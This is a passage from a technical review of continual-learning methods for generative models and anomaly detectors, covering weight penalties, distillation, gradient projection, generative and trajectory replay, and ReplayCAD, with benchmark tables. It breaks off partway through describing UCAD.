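3. The gradient with respect to A is proportional to (A − γI)xxᵀ. Wang and colleagues replace xxᵀ with the single number ‖x‖², so that every input's gradient is a multiple of the same matrix, A − γI.
4. If every gradient g points along one direction u, the Fisher matrix E[ggᵀ] is a multiple of uuᵀ. Such a matrix has rank 1, meaning that all its curvature lies along u.

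The replacement in the third step is not valid in general. When x has more than one component, xxᵀ is a matrix that changes with the direction of x, so the gradients need not align. The proof therefore fails, and only the measurements support a rank-1 matrix.

Those measurements are fairly strong for diffusion models. Wang and colleagues trained a model of handwritten digits small enough that they could compute its full Fisher matrix, and took 1,024 gradients at each of nine noise levels. The largest eigenvalue, the curvature along the strongest direction, was typically 10 to 100 times the next. A diagonal approximation missed nearly all of the matrix at every noise level. At high noise, one direction accounted for about 99% of the total curvature. In a VAE, the strongest direction accounted for only about 50%, rising to 85% when they made the KL term 1,000 times smaller. A rank-1 penalty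 is therefore less suitable for VAE-based detectors.

The penalty is

(λ/2) · c · (μᵀ(θ − θ_A))²

where μ is the average gradient on the old data and c sets the curvature along it. It needs about as much storage as the diagonal. If the old loss depends only on a − b, this penalty restricts only a − b and lets the update reach (1, 1). It does rely on training stopping slightly short of the minimum, because at an exact minimum the average gradient is zero and gives no direction.

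To test it, Wang and colleagues trained image generators on classes that arrived in groups. They split three datasets into five groups of two classes each, and a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into 20 groups of 50. They also used generative distillation, which trains the new model to match the old model's outputs on images the old model generated. The table gives the final FID, averaged over all groups, where lower is better.

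| Training | Digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 photographs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 102.6 | 104.0 | 115.4 | 265.9 |
| Diagonal EWC alone | 62.2 | 99.9 | 128.6 | 86.1 |
| Rank-1 EWC alone | 65.2 | 96.9 | 120.0 | 74.3 |
| Distillation alone | 10.1 | 19.1 | 61.2 | 69.0 |
| Distillation + diagonal EWC | 14.3 | 27.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 |
| Distillation + rank-1 EWC | 7.6 | 15.4 | 50.5 | 48.5 |
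| Joint training | 2.6 | 5.7 | 23.3 | 11.7 |

On the three smaller datasets, distillation accounted for most of the improvement. On the digits it lowered FID from 102.6 to 10.1, and adding the rank-1 penalty lowered it by another 2.5. Without distillation, the rank-1 penalty was no better than naive fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 and clearly beat the diagonal penalty only on ImageNet. The rank-1 penalty also helped distillation most on ImageNet, where adding it lowered FID from 69.0 to 48.5 and cut the average rise in FID on earlier groups from 46.2 to 15.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that separate tasks lead to separate solutions, which a penalty alone cannot reconcile, and that distillation first brings the model to a region that suits both tasks.

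The comparison may be unfair to diagonal EWC. Wang and colleagues list one penalty strength, λ = 15,000, for every method, although van de Ven's results suggest that different versions of F need different values. A badly chosen λ could explain why adding the diagonal penalty to distillation made all four results worse. In Wiest's diffusion test, diagonal EWC removed nearly all the forgetting on digits, but that test measured denoising error, which may stay low even when the finished images are poor.

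### Measuring importance during training

EWC measures importance after training has finished. Synaptic intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, records it while the model learns the old task. At each step, the program multiplies each weight's gradient by the change in that weight, which gives the weight's share of the change in the loss. Adding these up over the whole of training gives ω, the total fall in the loss due to that weight. The importance is then

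Ω = ω / (Δ² + ξ)

where Δ is the distance the weight moved from start to finish and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty on a later update is cΩ times the squared change in the weight, where c plays the role of λ.

In the two-weight example, suppose training on the old task began at (2, 2). Moving a to 0 lowered the loss by 20, and moving b to 0 lowered it by 0.2. Each weight moved a distance of 2, so dividing by the squared distance, 4, and ignoring ξ gives importances of 5 and 0.05. With c = 1, the penalty is 5a² + 0.05b², which equals the old loss. In real networks, noise in the gradients usually makes ω too large, so Zenke and colleagues recommend a smaller c.

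The method needs no separate pass over the old data, but the recording must run during the original training, so it can't help with a deployed model whose training nobody recorded. It may also protect pretrained models poorly. A weight that already had the right value hardly moves during training, so its ω is close to zero. Because of ξ, its importance is then also close to zero, even if the old task depends on it.

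Li and colleagues tested EWC and synaptic intelligence on UniAD, an anomaly detector that reconstructs image features. The table gives final image AUROC in percent.

| Products in order of arrival | No protection | EWC | Synaptic intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD, 14 together, then 1 | 85.7 | 92.8 | 85.7 |
| MVTec AD, 10 together, then 5 singly | 76.6 | 89.6 | 77.9 |
| MVTec AD, three at a time | 81.3 | 79.6 | 81.9 |
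| VisA, 8 together, then 4 singly | 72.2 | 72.3 | 69.8 |

EWC helped a great deal on MVTec AD when the first task contained most of the products, but not when the products arrived three at a time. On VisA, it added almost nothing to the final score, even after a large first task. Synaptic intelligence made little difference or made the results worse. Li and colleagues ran both as comparisons for their own method, so they may have tuned them less carefully.

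### Distillation on new inputs

Another option is to let the weights move freely but keep the model's outputs the same. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, do this with nothing but the old model and the new data:

1. They run the new images through the old classifier and record the probabilities it gives for the old classes.
2. They add outputs for the new classes and train only those at first.
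3. They then train all the weights to predict the new labels and, at the same time, to reproduce the recorded probabilities.

This is a form of distillation, which trains one network to copy another's outputs. Before comparing probabilities, Li and Hoiem take the square root of each and rescale the results to add up to one. A prediction of 90% and 10% becomes 75% and 25%, so the smaller probabilities count for more. Other measures of similarity worked nearly as well.

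The obvious weakness is that new images may reveal little about how the model treats old ones. Li and Hoiem acknowledge this but found that the method still preserved performance on old tasks well. They also discuss a nearly identical method, A-LTM, whose developers concluded that the old data were necessary. Li and Hoiem think the choice of tasks explains the disagreement, because they started with a large dataset and added smaller ones, whereas the A-LTM experiments did the reverse.

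Distillation on new inputs poses a further problem for anomaly detectors that use autoencoders. A classifier has separate outputs for old and new classes, so an update can preserve the old outputs while training the new ones, but an autoencoder produces only one reconstruction for each image. An autoencoder trained only on bottles reconstructs cables badly, and copying its outputs on photographs of cables would preserve the errors that the update should correct. Distillation on new inputs therefore works better for gradual drift, where the old outputs are still nearly right, than for a new product. Distilling on inputs that the old model generates avoids this conflict. Language model training often uses a related penalty, the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs.

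### Averaging the old and new weights

Weight averaging applies the restriction after training. The engineer fine-tunes a copy of the old model on the new data, then combines the two sets of weights:

θ = (1 − α)θ_old + αθ_new

Setting α to 0 gives the old model, and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The engineer can try many values without retraining, and the method needs neither old data nor importance values. In the original two-weight example, α = 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 1.26 on the old task and 0.25 on the new one. Weighting each average by the two tasks' curvatures instead gives (0.09, 0.91), the same answer as EWC.

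Averaging works only if the loss stays low, or at least doesn't rise sharply, along the straight line between the two models. This assumption that low-loss regions are connected can fail even when both models are good. Suppose two mixture models fit the bottles and cables of the toy example perfectly, one with its components at 0 and 4 and the other with them at 4 and 0. They describe the same distribution, but their average has both components at 2, where there is little real data.

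The hidden units of a neural network can swap places in the same way. Starting the new training from the old weights makes this less likely, especially if the update is short. But the separate solutions that Wang and colleagues describe would break the assumption even without any swapping. The only reliable check is to measure the old and new losses at several values of α. Measuring the old loss requires a sealed test set or help from whoever holds the old data.

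### Projecting the gradient

Gradient projection removes the part of each update that would cause forgetting, then applies the rest to the weights. CDAD, a diffusion-based anomaly detector by Li and colleagues, uses it in the layers of its image generator. Each layer multiplies its incoming features X by a weight matrix W. If an update changes W but leaves XW the same for the features of old images, the layer's output for those images doesn't change.

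For a detector that has learned bottles and must now learn cables, the steps are:

1. Run the bottle photographs through the model and collect the features entering each layer.
2. Use singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions that account for most of the features' total squared size. Keep the strongest ones until they reach 99.9% of it, and store them as the columns of a matrix U.
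3. Discard the photographs and the features.
4. While training on cables, compute the usual gradient G for each layer and replace it with G − UUᵀG, which removes every component along the stored directions.
5. After training, merge the directions that the cable features use into U.

If every bottle feature lies along (1, 0), a gradient of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The bottle features have no component in the second direction, so this step leaves their output unchanged, in line with Störk's formula.

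Unlike EWC, projection does not approximate the old loss. But it blocks all movement along the stored directions, even when that movement would help both tasks, and each new product leaves fewer directions available for learning. Li and colleagues found that storing every direction minimised forgetting but lowered overall performance.

The features of a diffusion model take up a lot of memory because the model processes each image many times. Using singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the main directions of these features needed 157 GB for ten images. Li and colleagues reduced this to about 17 GB by handling one image at a time. After each image, they combine the stored directions with the next image's features and run the SVD again.

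Their proof that this loses nothing assumes that the SVD discards nothing, but the 99.9% cut-off does discard some directions. As the formula is written, every stored direction has length 1, however many old features it represents. If a merge adds 50,000 new feature vectors, also of length 1, the program can discard 0.1% of the total squared length, or about 50. That is enough to drop about 50 old directions that the new images don't use but old products may need. A long series of products requires many merges, so this loss could recur.

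Li and colleagues trained CDAD on ten MVTec AD products together, then on five more one at a time. They reported a final image AUROC of 94.9%, with 1.0 point lost to forgetting. Without projection, the final score was 90.6% and the loss was 5.4 points. Projection made a larger difference when CDAD lacked its other main component, a network that masks suspicious regions of the input, raising the final score from 82.6% to 94.3%.

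These tests involved at most five updates. When Chae and colleagues later reran CDAD with all 15 products arriving one at a time, it finished at only 63.3%. Lost directions might explain part of this, but neither study tested that. The rerun shows that projection can fail over a long series of small tasks, which a factory would face if it added products one by one.

### Penalising weights or outputs

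Whether to restrict the weights or the outputs seems to depend on how much the model had learned before the first task. Smith and colleagues compared the two in 2022 on their sequence of 100 kinds of object in ten batches, adding the weight penalties to output distillation instead of using them alone. The figures are final accuracy.

| Method | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| Output distillation | 25.2% | 26.6% |
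| Output distillation + EWC | 22.7% | 31.1% |
| Output distillation + equal penalty on all weights | 21.6% | 35.6% |

Without pretraining, the weight penalties reduced forgetting but also prevented the network from learning new classes well. A pretrained network already has useful features and needs to change less, so the same restriction does little to hinder its learning of new classes.

Smith and colleagues then used each method separately on a pretrained Transformer, training only some of its attention weights. The task was to recognize 200 kinds of object in drawings, cartoons and other unusual styles. An equal penalty on all those weights reached 76.1% accuracy, close to the 77.1% of joint training. Output distillation reached 66.7% and EWC only 64.7%. However, the equal penalty had an advantage over EWC because it needs no importance values, so it could keep the weights close to their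 pretrained values from the first task, whereas EWC started with the second.

Newer evidence supports importance weighting but doesn't settle whether it is better to constrain weights or outputs. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that EWC clearly beat an equal penalty on every weight when the model was told which task each example came from. Wiest tested an improvement to EWC on the same unusual-style pictures, but didn't compare it with an equal penalty or with distillation. Wang and colleagues' results for diffusion models favour constraining outputs, but their distillation used generated images, which are better inputs for it than new data.

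None of these studies compares the two approaches in a pretrained anomaly detector. An engineer with such a detector could sensibly start by penalizing changes to all weights equally, because this requires only the deployed model and a few trial values of λ. Output distillation is also worth testing if the change is gradual, but for a new product it needs inputs that resemble the old ones.

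## Replaying old data generated by the model itself

Distillation for a new product needs inputs that resemble the old ones. If the old model can generate data, it can produce these inputs. In generative replay, the engineer trains the new version on this generated data together with real new data. This method doesn't limit how far the weights move, so the engineer doesn't have to guess which changes are harmless, but an update can preserve only what the old model can generate.

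### From random inputs to generated images

Anthony Robins tested an early version, which he called pseudo-rehearsal, in 1995 on small networks that could not generate anything. He fed random inputs to a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these input-output pairs with the new training examples. This can work if the random inputs resemble the real ones, but random pixels look nothing like bottles, so a network could keep its responses to random pixels and still forget what it learned about bottles.

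In 2017 Hanul Shin and colleagues replaced the random inputs with images from a generative model. For a line that has handled bottles and now has to handle cables as well, the procedure is:

1. Freeze a copy of the generator that learned bottles.
2. Draw bottle pictures from the copy.
3. Mix them with real photographs of cables.
4. Train the generator on the mixture, so that it can supply both products at the next update.
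5. Train the detector on the same mixture, then delete the photographs of cables.

Shin and colleagues paired a GAN generator with a classifier, so they also needed labels for the generated images, which they took from the previous version of the classifier. An anomaly detector that learns only from normal data needs no labels. If the detector is a VAE or a flow, it can also generate the replay data, so it needs no second network.

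In the two-Gaussian example, the old model matches the old data distribution exactly, so samples from N(0,1) are as good as the real old data. Training on equal parts replayed and new data then gives the same result as joint training. A generator trained on photographs is never exact, which causes most of the problems with replay.

### What the replay weight aims at

Let q be the distribution of the old data, q′ the distribution of the new data, and λ the share of each training batch that comes from the generator. If the generator is exact, the batches follow the mixture

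λq + (1 − λ)q′

The model trains only on these batches, so if it perfectly fits them, it reproduces this mixture. With λ = 0.7, it generates old data 70% of the time. Setting λ to 0 gives naive fine-tuning.

Palma, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Replay*, prove that the same mixture is also the best compromise between the two tasks by a standard measure. They look for the distribution ρ that minimises

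λ KL(q ‖ ρ) + (1 − λ) KL(q′ ‖ ρ)

The two KL divergences are the averages of log(q/ρ) over q and log(q′/ρ) over q′. In their weighted sum, only −λ∫q log ρ and −(1 − λ)∫q′ log ρ depend on ρ. These add up to −∫q̃ log ρ, where q̃ = λq + (1 − λ)q′ is the mixture, and this equals KL(q̃ ‖ ρ) plus a constant. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the minimum is at ρ = q̃.

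The KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. The forward version, KL(q ‖ ρ), averages over the old data, so it becomes very large if ρ gives almost no probability to something common in those data. It therefore heavily penalizes a model for losing a whole product, but less for also generating things absent from the old data. This is why the single Gaussian spreads over both groups and peaks in the gap between them.

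To check the theory, Palma and colleagues trained a small model on one cluster of points in a plane, then updated it with a second cluster, using values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. The share of generated points in the old cluster followed λ closely, as it did with joint training on real data. After naive fine-tuning, the model generated no points in the old cluster.

### Shares over a series of updates

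Each update multiplies the shares of all earlier tasks by λ and gives the new task a share of 1 − λ. If λ stays constant, a task that arrived m updates ago has a share of λᵐ(1 − λ), except for the first task, which started with a share of 1 and has λᵀ⁻¹ after T tasks. To keep the shares equal, λ has to be k/(k + 1) at each update, where k is the number of tasks already learned. Over five tasks, λ rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

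| Replay weight | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.5 | 6.25% | 6.25% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| Constant, 0.9 | 65.6% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 9% | 10% |
| k/(k + 1) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Mixing old and new data half and half at every update leaves the first product with an eighth of the newest one's share, even though the split looks equal. A high constant weight on the old data instead favours the first product over all the others.

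Unequal shares can make an anomaly detector raise more false alarms on older tasks, even if the model has learned every task perfectly. Suppose the five tasks are Gaussians that hardly overlap, and the score is the negative log-likelihood. The newest task, with a share of 50%, has scores log 2, or 0.69, higher than it would have in a model of its own. The oldest task, with a share of 6.25%, has scores log 16, or 2.77, higher. If a common threshold flags the newest task's data beyond three standard deviations, it flags the oldest task's data beyond 2.2. The oldest task's false alarm rate is then 2.8%, about ten times that of the newest. Equal shares raise all the scores by the same amount, so one threshold works for all five tasks.

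The engineer can also search for the weight. In the version that Palma and colleagues call adaptive, the engineer runs each update several times with different weights and keeps the result that does best on held-out data from the old and new tasks. This multiplies the computation needed for training. It also requires real old data, if only for testing, so an engineer who has had to delete all of it can't use this method.

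A search doesn't always find a better balance than equal shares. In one of their tests, a model trained on gene activity in blood cells learned how the cells of eight donors respond to immune signals, then took on four more donors one at a time. The search produced weights well below k/(k + 1), but trajectory replay, the method they propose, did better with equal shares. The correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.45 for the original donors and 0.52 for the later ones, compared with 0.44 and 0.50 with the searched weights. This may be because the search optimizes the weight only for the current update, which can leave too little of the old data for later updates.

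### Copies of copies

After the first update, the generator has learned bottles partly or entirely from its own pictures of them. Each later update uses pictures from the most recently updated generator. By the end of the fifth task, the pictures of the first product have gone through four rounds of copying, and those of the fourth product through one.

Small errors can add up this way. Suppose a generator of N(0,1) makes the spread 5% too narrow in each round. After four rounds the standard deviation is 0.81, and a three-sigma detector accepts only values from about −2.4 to 2.4. It flags 1.5% of the old normal data, up from 0.3% at the start. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because they all have the same bias.

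Using more samples reduces sampling error. Each time a Gaussian is refit by maximum likelihood to n samples from its previous version, its expected variance is multiplied by (n − 1)/n. After 50 rounds, the expected variance is 61% of its original value with 100 samples per round, and more than 99% with 10,000.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this kind of decline model collapse in 2023, after studying models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The models first lose the tails of the distribution, where the rare examples are. Fresh real data can halt the decline, but a rehearsal-free update has real data only for the new task. With generative replay, all the training data for the old tasks is therefore generated by the model.

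Palma and colleagues saw errors accumulate even in a very easy case, with five well-separated clusters arranged in a ring and arriving one at a time. Ordinary generative replay kept all five clusters, but as more tasks arrived, the generated points moved further from the correct distribution and were split less evenly among the clusters. The damage from naive fine-tuning was still two to three orders of magnitude greater.

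### Learning the old model's predictions

Ordinary replay treats a generated image as if it were a real photograph. If the generator smears the rim of a bottle, the new model learns that bottles have smeared rims. Generative distillation, which Sergi Masip and colleagues developed for diffusion models, uses the same images in a different way:

1. The old model generates a finished image.
2. The training program adds a random amount of noise to it.
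3. Both models predict the noise, and the new model learns to match the old model's prediction.

In ordinary replay, the new model would instead learn to predict the noise the program actually added, and so to recover that particular image with all its flaws. The old model's prediction is a better target because it reflects what that model learned from its own training data, and it may even help correct a smeared rim towards a sharp one. It also varies less, since many different images could produce the same noisy picture and the prediction averages over them.

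This method produced most of the improvement in Wang and colleagues' tests on small images, but it still has to generate a complete image before adding noise to it.

### Stopping the trajectory early

Trajectory replay is designed for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and does not use finished images. A flow-matching model starts with pure noise at time 0 and moves it along a learned velocity field until it becomes an image at time 1. In training, the program picks a real image x₁ and some noise x₀, chooses a random point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the direction x₁ − x₀. Many lines pass near any point, so the network learns their average direction.

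An update with trajectory replay repeats these steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the old model and pick a random time t between 0 and 1.
2. Start from noise and follow the old model's velocity field, but only as far as time t.
3. Train the new model to match the old model's velocity at the point reached.
4. Train it on the new data with ordinary flow matching.
5. Weight the loss from the old model by λ and the loss from the new data by 1 − λ.

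Palma and colleagues work out the velocity field that minimises the combined loss. Write b and b′ for the velocities that lead to the old and new data, and p and p′ for how densely the two sets of trajectories pass through a point at time t. The best velocity there is

v = (λpb + (1 − λ)p′b′) / (λp + (1 − λ)p′)

The combined velocity at each point is an average of the old and new velocities, weighted by λ and by how densely each task's trajectories pass through that point. If old trajectories are nine times as dense as new ones there and λ is 0.5, the old velocity gets 90% of the weight. Following this field from noise to time 1 gives exactly the mixture λq + (1 − λ)q′.

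In the two-Gaussian example, both tasks start from the same noise. At time 0, a point x has velocity −x towards the old data and 4 − x towards the new data. With λ = 0.5, the average is 2 − x, so every point first moves towards 2, in the empty region between the two datasets. Later, the two densities separate, and each point increasingly follows the velocity of whichever task has the higher density around it. The points end up around 0 and 4.

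They also connect this loss to the forward KL divergence at the end of the path. For straight-line training, that divergence equals the same squared differences in velocity, with each time t weighted by t/(1 − t). A perfect model minimises both, but among imperfect models a lower training loss can come with a higher KL divergence, because the divergence gives far more weight to errors near the end of the path, while the training loss weights all times equally.

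With steps of 0.05, stopping early saves time by reducing the number of evaluations of the old network from 20 per sample to an average of 11.5, including the extra evaluation that supplies the target.

It also reduces error. A program that follows a velocity field in straight steps goes slightly off course at each step, and the field can amplify earlier mistakes. A standard bound on the error at time t is

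(Mh / 2L)(eᴸᵗ − 1)

where h is the step size, M limits how sharply the path bends, and L limits how quickly the velocity changes from one point to the next. Averaged over random stopping times, the bound is always less than half its value at time 1. For L = 2 it is about a third, and for L = 5 about a fifth.

The remaining error also does less harm than in ordinary replay, where a wrong endpoint becomes a false example of the old data. In trajectory replay, a wrong intermediate point only means that the two models are compared at an unusual point, where the old model's velocity is still the correct target. This argument covers only the points that the program reaches, so nothing preserves the old model's behaviour elsewhere. Trajectory replay also does not correct the old model's own mistakes, which carry over to every later version.

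### Tests on everyday images

Palma and colleagues compared the methods on three image datasets. They split Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs) into five sequential tasks of two classes each, and a set of 100 ImageNet classes into three sequential tasks. The table shows the final FID (lower is better) against real test images from all the classes, averaged over three runs.

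| Method | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 64.6 | 51.2 | 103.4 |
| Generative replay, equal shares | 63.9 | 92.4 | 91.3 |
| Generative replay, searched weights | 35.0 | 43.3 | 88.4 |
| Generative distillation | 25.5 | 38.5 | 85.5 |
| Trajectory replay, equal shares | 22.1 | 38.6 | 70.4 |
| Trajectory replay, searched weights | 21.1 | 31.4 | 70.0 |
| Joint training | 12.5 | 25.9 | 50.7 |

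The best result on CIFAR-10, 31.4, depends on weights chosen by a search that uses held-out real images from the old classes. With equal weights, which need no old data, trajectory replay scored 38.6, level with distillation. On ImageNet, trajectory replay keeps its advantage without the search, but the standard error with equal weights is 9.2 points.

With equal shares, ordinary generative replay did much worse on CIFAR-10 than naive fine-tuning. It preserved the old classes better, since the class proportions among its images were closer to the real ones. But by the fifth task, four-fifths of the training data were generated, and the images had become so poor that FID rose anyway. The search gave old data less weight, which improved the images without making the class proportions worse. Trajectory replay needed less correction, and on the two smaller datasets its searched weights stayed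 close to the equal-share value of k/(k + 1).

Trajectory replay also loses little quality when the path is much cruder. Palma and colleagues trained a second network to predict the average velocity over a long stretch of the path, so that one large step could replace all the small ones. With weights found by search, this change raised trajectory replay's FID on CIFAR-10 only from 31.4 to 33.3, compared with a rise from 43.3 to 55.8 for ordinary replay. Still, no method without stored data performed nearly as well as joint training on ImageNet, and on the smaller datasets all of these methods still favoured recent classes. None of these tests involved more than five tasks or measured anomaly detection.

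### Cells photographed weeks apart

Their microscopy test is closer to the drift that occurs in a factory. The images show human bone cancer cells in which researchers have suppressed one of 1,071 genes. The cells came in three batches, weeks apart, with the same genes suppressed but different staining and imaging conditions. The table gives FID after the third batch, with equal shares for both replay methods.

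| Method | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 36.0 | 83.0 | 26.0 | 24.5 |
| Generative distillation | 80.9 | 82.1 | 42.0 | 46.4 |
| Generative replay | 70.9 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Trajectory replay | 40.5 | 23.1 | 28.6 | 17.2 |
| Replay of stored real images | 29.7 | 19.6 | 26.3 | 12.2 |

Repeated copying hurt ordinary replay on the first batch, where it scored 70.9 after copying the data twice. On the third batch, which it learned from real data, it did almost as well as using stored images. Trajectory replay lost much less on the first batch.

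After naive fine-tuning on the second batch, the model's FID on the first had risen to about 97. Training on the third batch then restored performance on the first, because the two happen to have similar brightness and staining. By the end, naive fine-tuning therefore appeared to have preserved the first batch best of all the methods without stored data. Testing only at that point would have missed the earlier collapse.

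Distillation did worse overall than naive fine-tuning, although it had been one of the better methods on everyday photographs. Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because distillation also did badly on the newest batch, with an FID of 42.0 against 26.0. Palma and colleagues ran the method themselves, and it is the only entry in the comparison that they label as a diffusion model, so the model type or settings may explain part of the gap. The result is a reason not to choose a replay method by its scores on everyday photographs.

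### ReplayCAD

An anomaly detector has to find a scratch a few pixels wide, so it needs replayed images with accurate fine detail. In Dalle Pezze and colleagues' study, replaying images of old products that a VAE generated from noise worked no better than naive fine-tuning. *ReplayCAD* uses a large text-to-image diffusion model already trained on a broad collection of images, rather than training a generator from scratch.

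For each product, the method does the following:

1. It freezes the diffusion model and adds a few adjustable vectors to a short prompt such as "a photo of a".
2. It tunes these vectors until the frozen model is good at removing noise from photographs of the product. They then work like a made-up word for that product.
3. It uses a separate network, Segment Anything, to outline the object in each photograph, and learns how to steer the diffusion model with such outlines.
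4. It keeps the vectors. When another product arrives, it generates pictures of the old ones and trains a detector on these and the new photographs together.

The outlines add variety. With the vectors alone, the generated objects vary too little in position and shape, so a detector trained only on upright screws could flag a tilted one.

With this design, the generator also doesn't have to relearn bottles from its own pictures at every update, because the vectors for bottles come from real photographs and stay fixed. Any flaws in the pictures remain, but they shouldn't grow from one update to the next as they do in Shin and colleagues' procedure.

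### Generated pictures against real photographs

*Does Continual Anomaly Detection Require Continual Training?* compares ReplayCAD with the same detector trained on real photographs. One version used a separate detector for each product, and the test program specified which one to use. Another used a single detector trained on all the products together.

| Training | MVTec AD, image AUROC | MVTec AD, pixel precision | VisA, image AUROC | VisA, pixel precision |
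|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated replay, one detector | 94.27% | 51.51% | 88.28% | 41.96% |
| Real photographs, separate detectors | 95.65% | 56.19% | not tested | not tested |
| Real photographs, one detector | 98.89% | 56.94% | 95.94% | 44.25% |

Generated replay is a strong method by the standards of this field. In the same study, it scored more than 20 points higher than CDAD and IUF on MVTec AD, although each method used its own evaluation code. When Chae and colleagues reran ReplayCAD on MVTec AD, its image AUROC was only half a point below the published 94.8%.

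Replay with generated pictures looks weaker when compared with training on real data. The detector trained on all the real photographs had an AUROC of 98.89%, which means that it scores a normal image as more anomalous than a defective one in 1.1% of random pairs. With generated pictures of the old products, the AUROC was 94.27%, so this happens in 5.7% of pairs, about five times as often. The shared detector trained on real photographs also beat separate detectors for each product, so training on several products together can improve detection when the data are real. With generated pictures, the shared detector did slightly worse than the separate ones.

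The gap of 4.6 points between generated and real data has a 95% interval of 2.4 to 7.1. The interval accounts for variation between products but not between training runs, because each version was trained only once. The versions also took different numbers of training steps, since each made 200 passes over a data set of a different size. Run-to-run variation and the unequal step counts could both shift the gap somewhat, but the gap on VisA is even larger, at 7.7 points.

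The loss of detail is already visible after one update. When ReplayCAD learned cables after bottles, its image AUROC on bottles fell by only 1.6 points, but its pixel precision fell from 79.2% to 71.5%. A generated image can capture a bottle's general appearance but get the texture of the glass wrong.

Overall measures of image quality may not reveal such errors. Shen and colleagues used four generators with similar FIDs to replay faces for a fake-face detector. The detector did well with two of them but confused real faces with fake ones when trained with the other two, which resembled the program that had made the fakes. Their replayed "real" faces carried the same faint traces as the fakes. Shen and colleagues therefore rely less on the "real" label when replayed faces lie close to the new fakes in the detector's feature space. A factory could have the opposite problem. If the generator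 tends to blur fine textures, the detector learns that blurred texture is normal and may overlook a worn patch.

### Normal cases that the generator leaves out

Rare kinds of normal data are the easiest to lose. In the earlier example, 2% of last year's bottles were green. If the generator gives green bottles only a hundredth of the probability they should have, the forward KL divergence rises by just 0.07. The same mistake with all bottles, in a mixture that is half bottles, would raise it by 1.96. Training therefore puts little pressure on the generator to get green bottles right.

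The mistake greatly affects the detector. If the score is based on negative log-likelihood, a hundredfold drop in probability adds 4.6 to the score of every green bottle. In a Gaussian model, the score rises by only 4.5 from the most normal value to the three-sigma limit, so a detector with a comparable threshold would flag nearly all green bottles.

Repeated replay makes the loss permanent. A correct generator would include about 16 green bottles in 800 pictures. The faulty one would include none in 85% of such sets, and a generator then trained on one of those sets would have no examples from which to relearn green bottles.

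*CADE* (Hashimoto, Konishi and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem with rare anomalies. Its detector for surveillance video learns from footage labelled as containing an incident or not, and most of the footage is normal. A single generator drifted towards normal scenes and produced too few useful examples of incidents, so CADE uses two generators, one for normal footage and one for anomalies. The same approach could protect a rare kind of normal item. In ReplayCAD, for example, green bottles could have their own vectors, as if they were a separate product, and the engineer could decide how many to replay.

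That works only for rare cases that somebody notices while the photographs still exist. Sampling settings matter too. Many image generators have a guidance setting that makes pictures sharper and more typical but less varied. In the ImageNet test, Palma and colleagues used guidance for the final images but switched it off for replay.

### What replay costs

Generating old data takes time at every update. In *How can Diffusion Models Evolve into Continual Generators?*, Liu, Ji and Chen (2025) stored real images instead, because generating past samples for each batch would have made training two to three times as long. Trajectory replay reduces this time but does not eliminate it. Complete runs were 1.2 times as fast as with ordinary replay on Fashion-MNIST and 1.65 times as fast on ImageNet, saving about 25 hours on the latter.

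The amount of training per update also grows with the number of tasks. If each product gets an equal share of the data, nine-tenths of the data in the update for the tenth product are generated. If the number of real examples per new product stays constant, that update needs ten times as many examples as training on the new product alone.

Preparing the generator takes most of the time in ReplayCAD. On the 15 products of MVTec AD, Chae and colleagues measured a total of 50.1 hours on one graphics card, with 45.8 hours for preparing the generator, 1.1 for producing pictures and 3.3 for training the detector. Training one detector on all the real photographs took 2.2 hours.

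Work on the generator takes about three hours per product and has to happen while the photographs still exist. That fits a deadline of a day, but perhaps not a deadline of a few hours if several products arrive together. Once deployed, the updated detector doesn't need the generator, and it takes up 383 MB.

Between updates, however, the factory has to keep the shared diffusion model, which takes 6.15 GB. All 3,629 training photographs in MVTec AD would take about 0.7 GB uncompressed at 256 by 256 pixels. ReplayCAD therefore suits a factory that has to delete its photographs, but makes little sense for one that is only short of disk space.

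## Freezing what works and adding new parts

Methods that limit weight changes or replay generated images use one shared detector, which every update alters. The modular approach freezes the part that inspects bottles and adds a new part for cables.

If the old part's weights and score statistics stay fixed, last year's bottles get exactly the same scores as before, however many products are added later. Freezing doesn't depend on a good approximation of the old loss, as EWC does, or on a good generator, as replay does.

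Freezing a model's weights does not by itself prevent forgetting. When Chae and colleagues froze DNE's network but re-estimated one shared Gaussian at each update, image AUROC on older products fell by an average of 0.77 points on MVTec AD and 1.80 on VisA. With a separate, fixed Gaussian for each product, it did not fall.

The drawbacks of the modular approach are that the system grows with every product and that something has to decide which part of it should evaluate an unlabelled image. On many lines, staff know from the production schedule whether bottles or cables are running, so they know which part to use. On a mixed line, the system usually picks the part that fits the image best.

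This avoids the false alarms of the CMS ensemble, where an alarm from any one model was enough to flag an input, but the system accepts a wider range of inputs as components are added. In the Gaussian example, the old model accepts a range six units wide, and each well-separated component adds another six. The old detector would flag a bottle with a reading of 4, but the two-part system accepts it as a normal cable.

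### Feature banks on a frozen network

*Unsupervised Continual Anomaly Detection with Contrastively-learned Prompt* (2024) introduced UCAD, which uses a frozen, pretrained Transformer and stores three things for each product:

- **Keys:** 196 feature vectors that identify the product.
- **A prompt:** a small set of learned vectors, added to the inputs of the network's layers to adapt its features to the product.
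- **A feature bank:** 196 feature vectors from patches of normal images.

To inspect an image, UCAD does the following:

1. It runs the image through the network without a prompt and compares the features with every product's keys.
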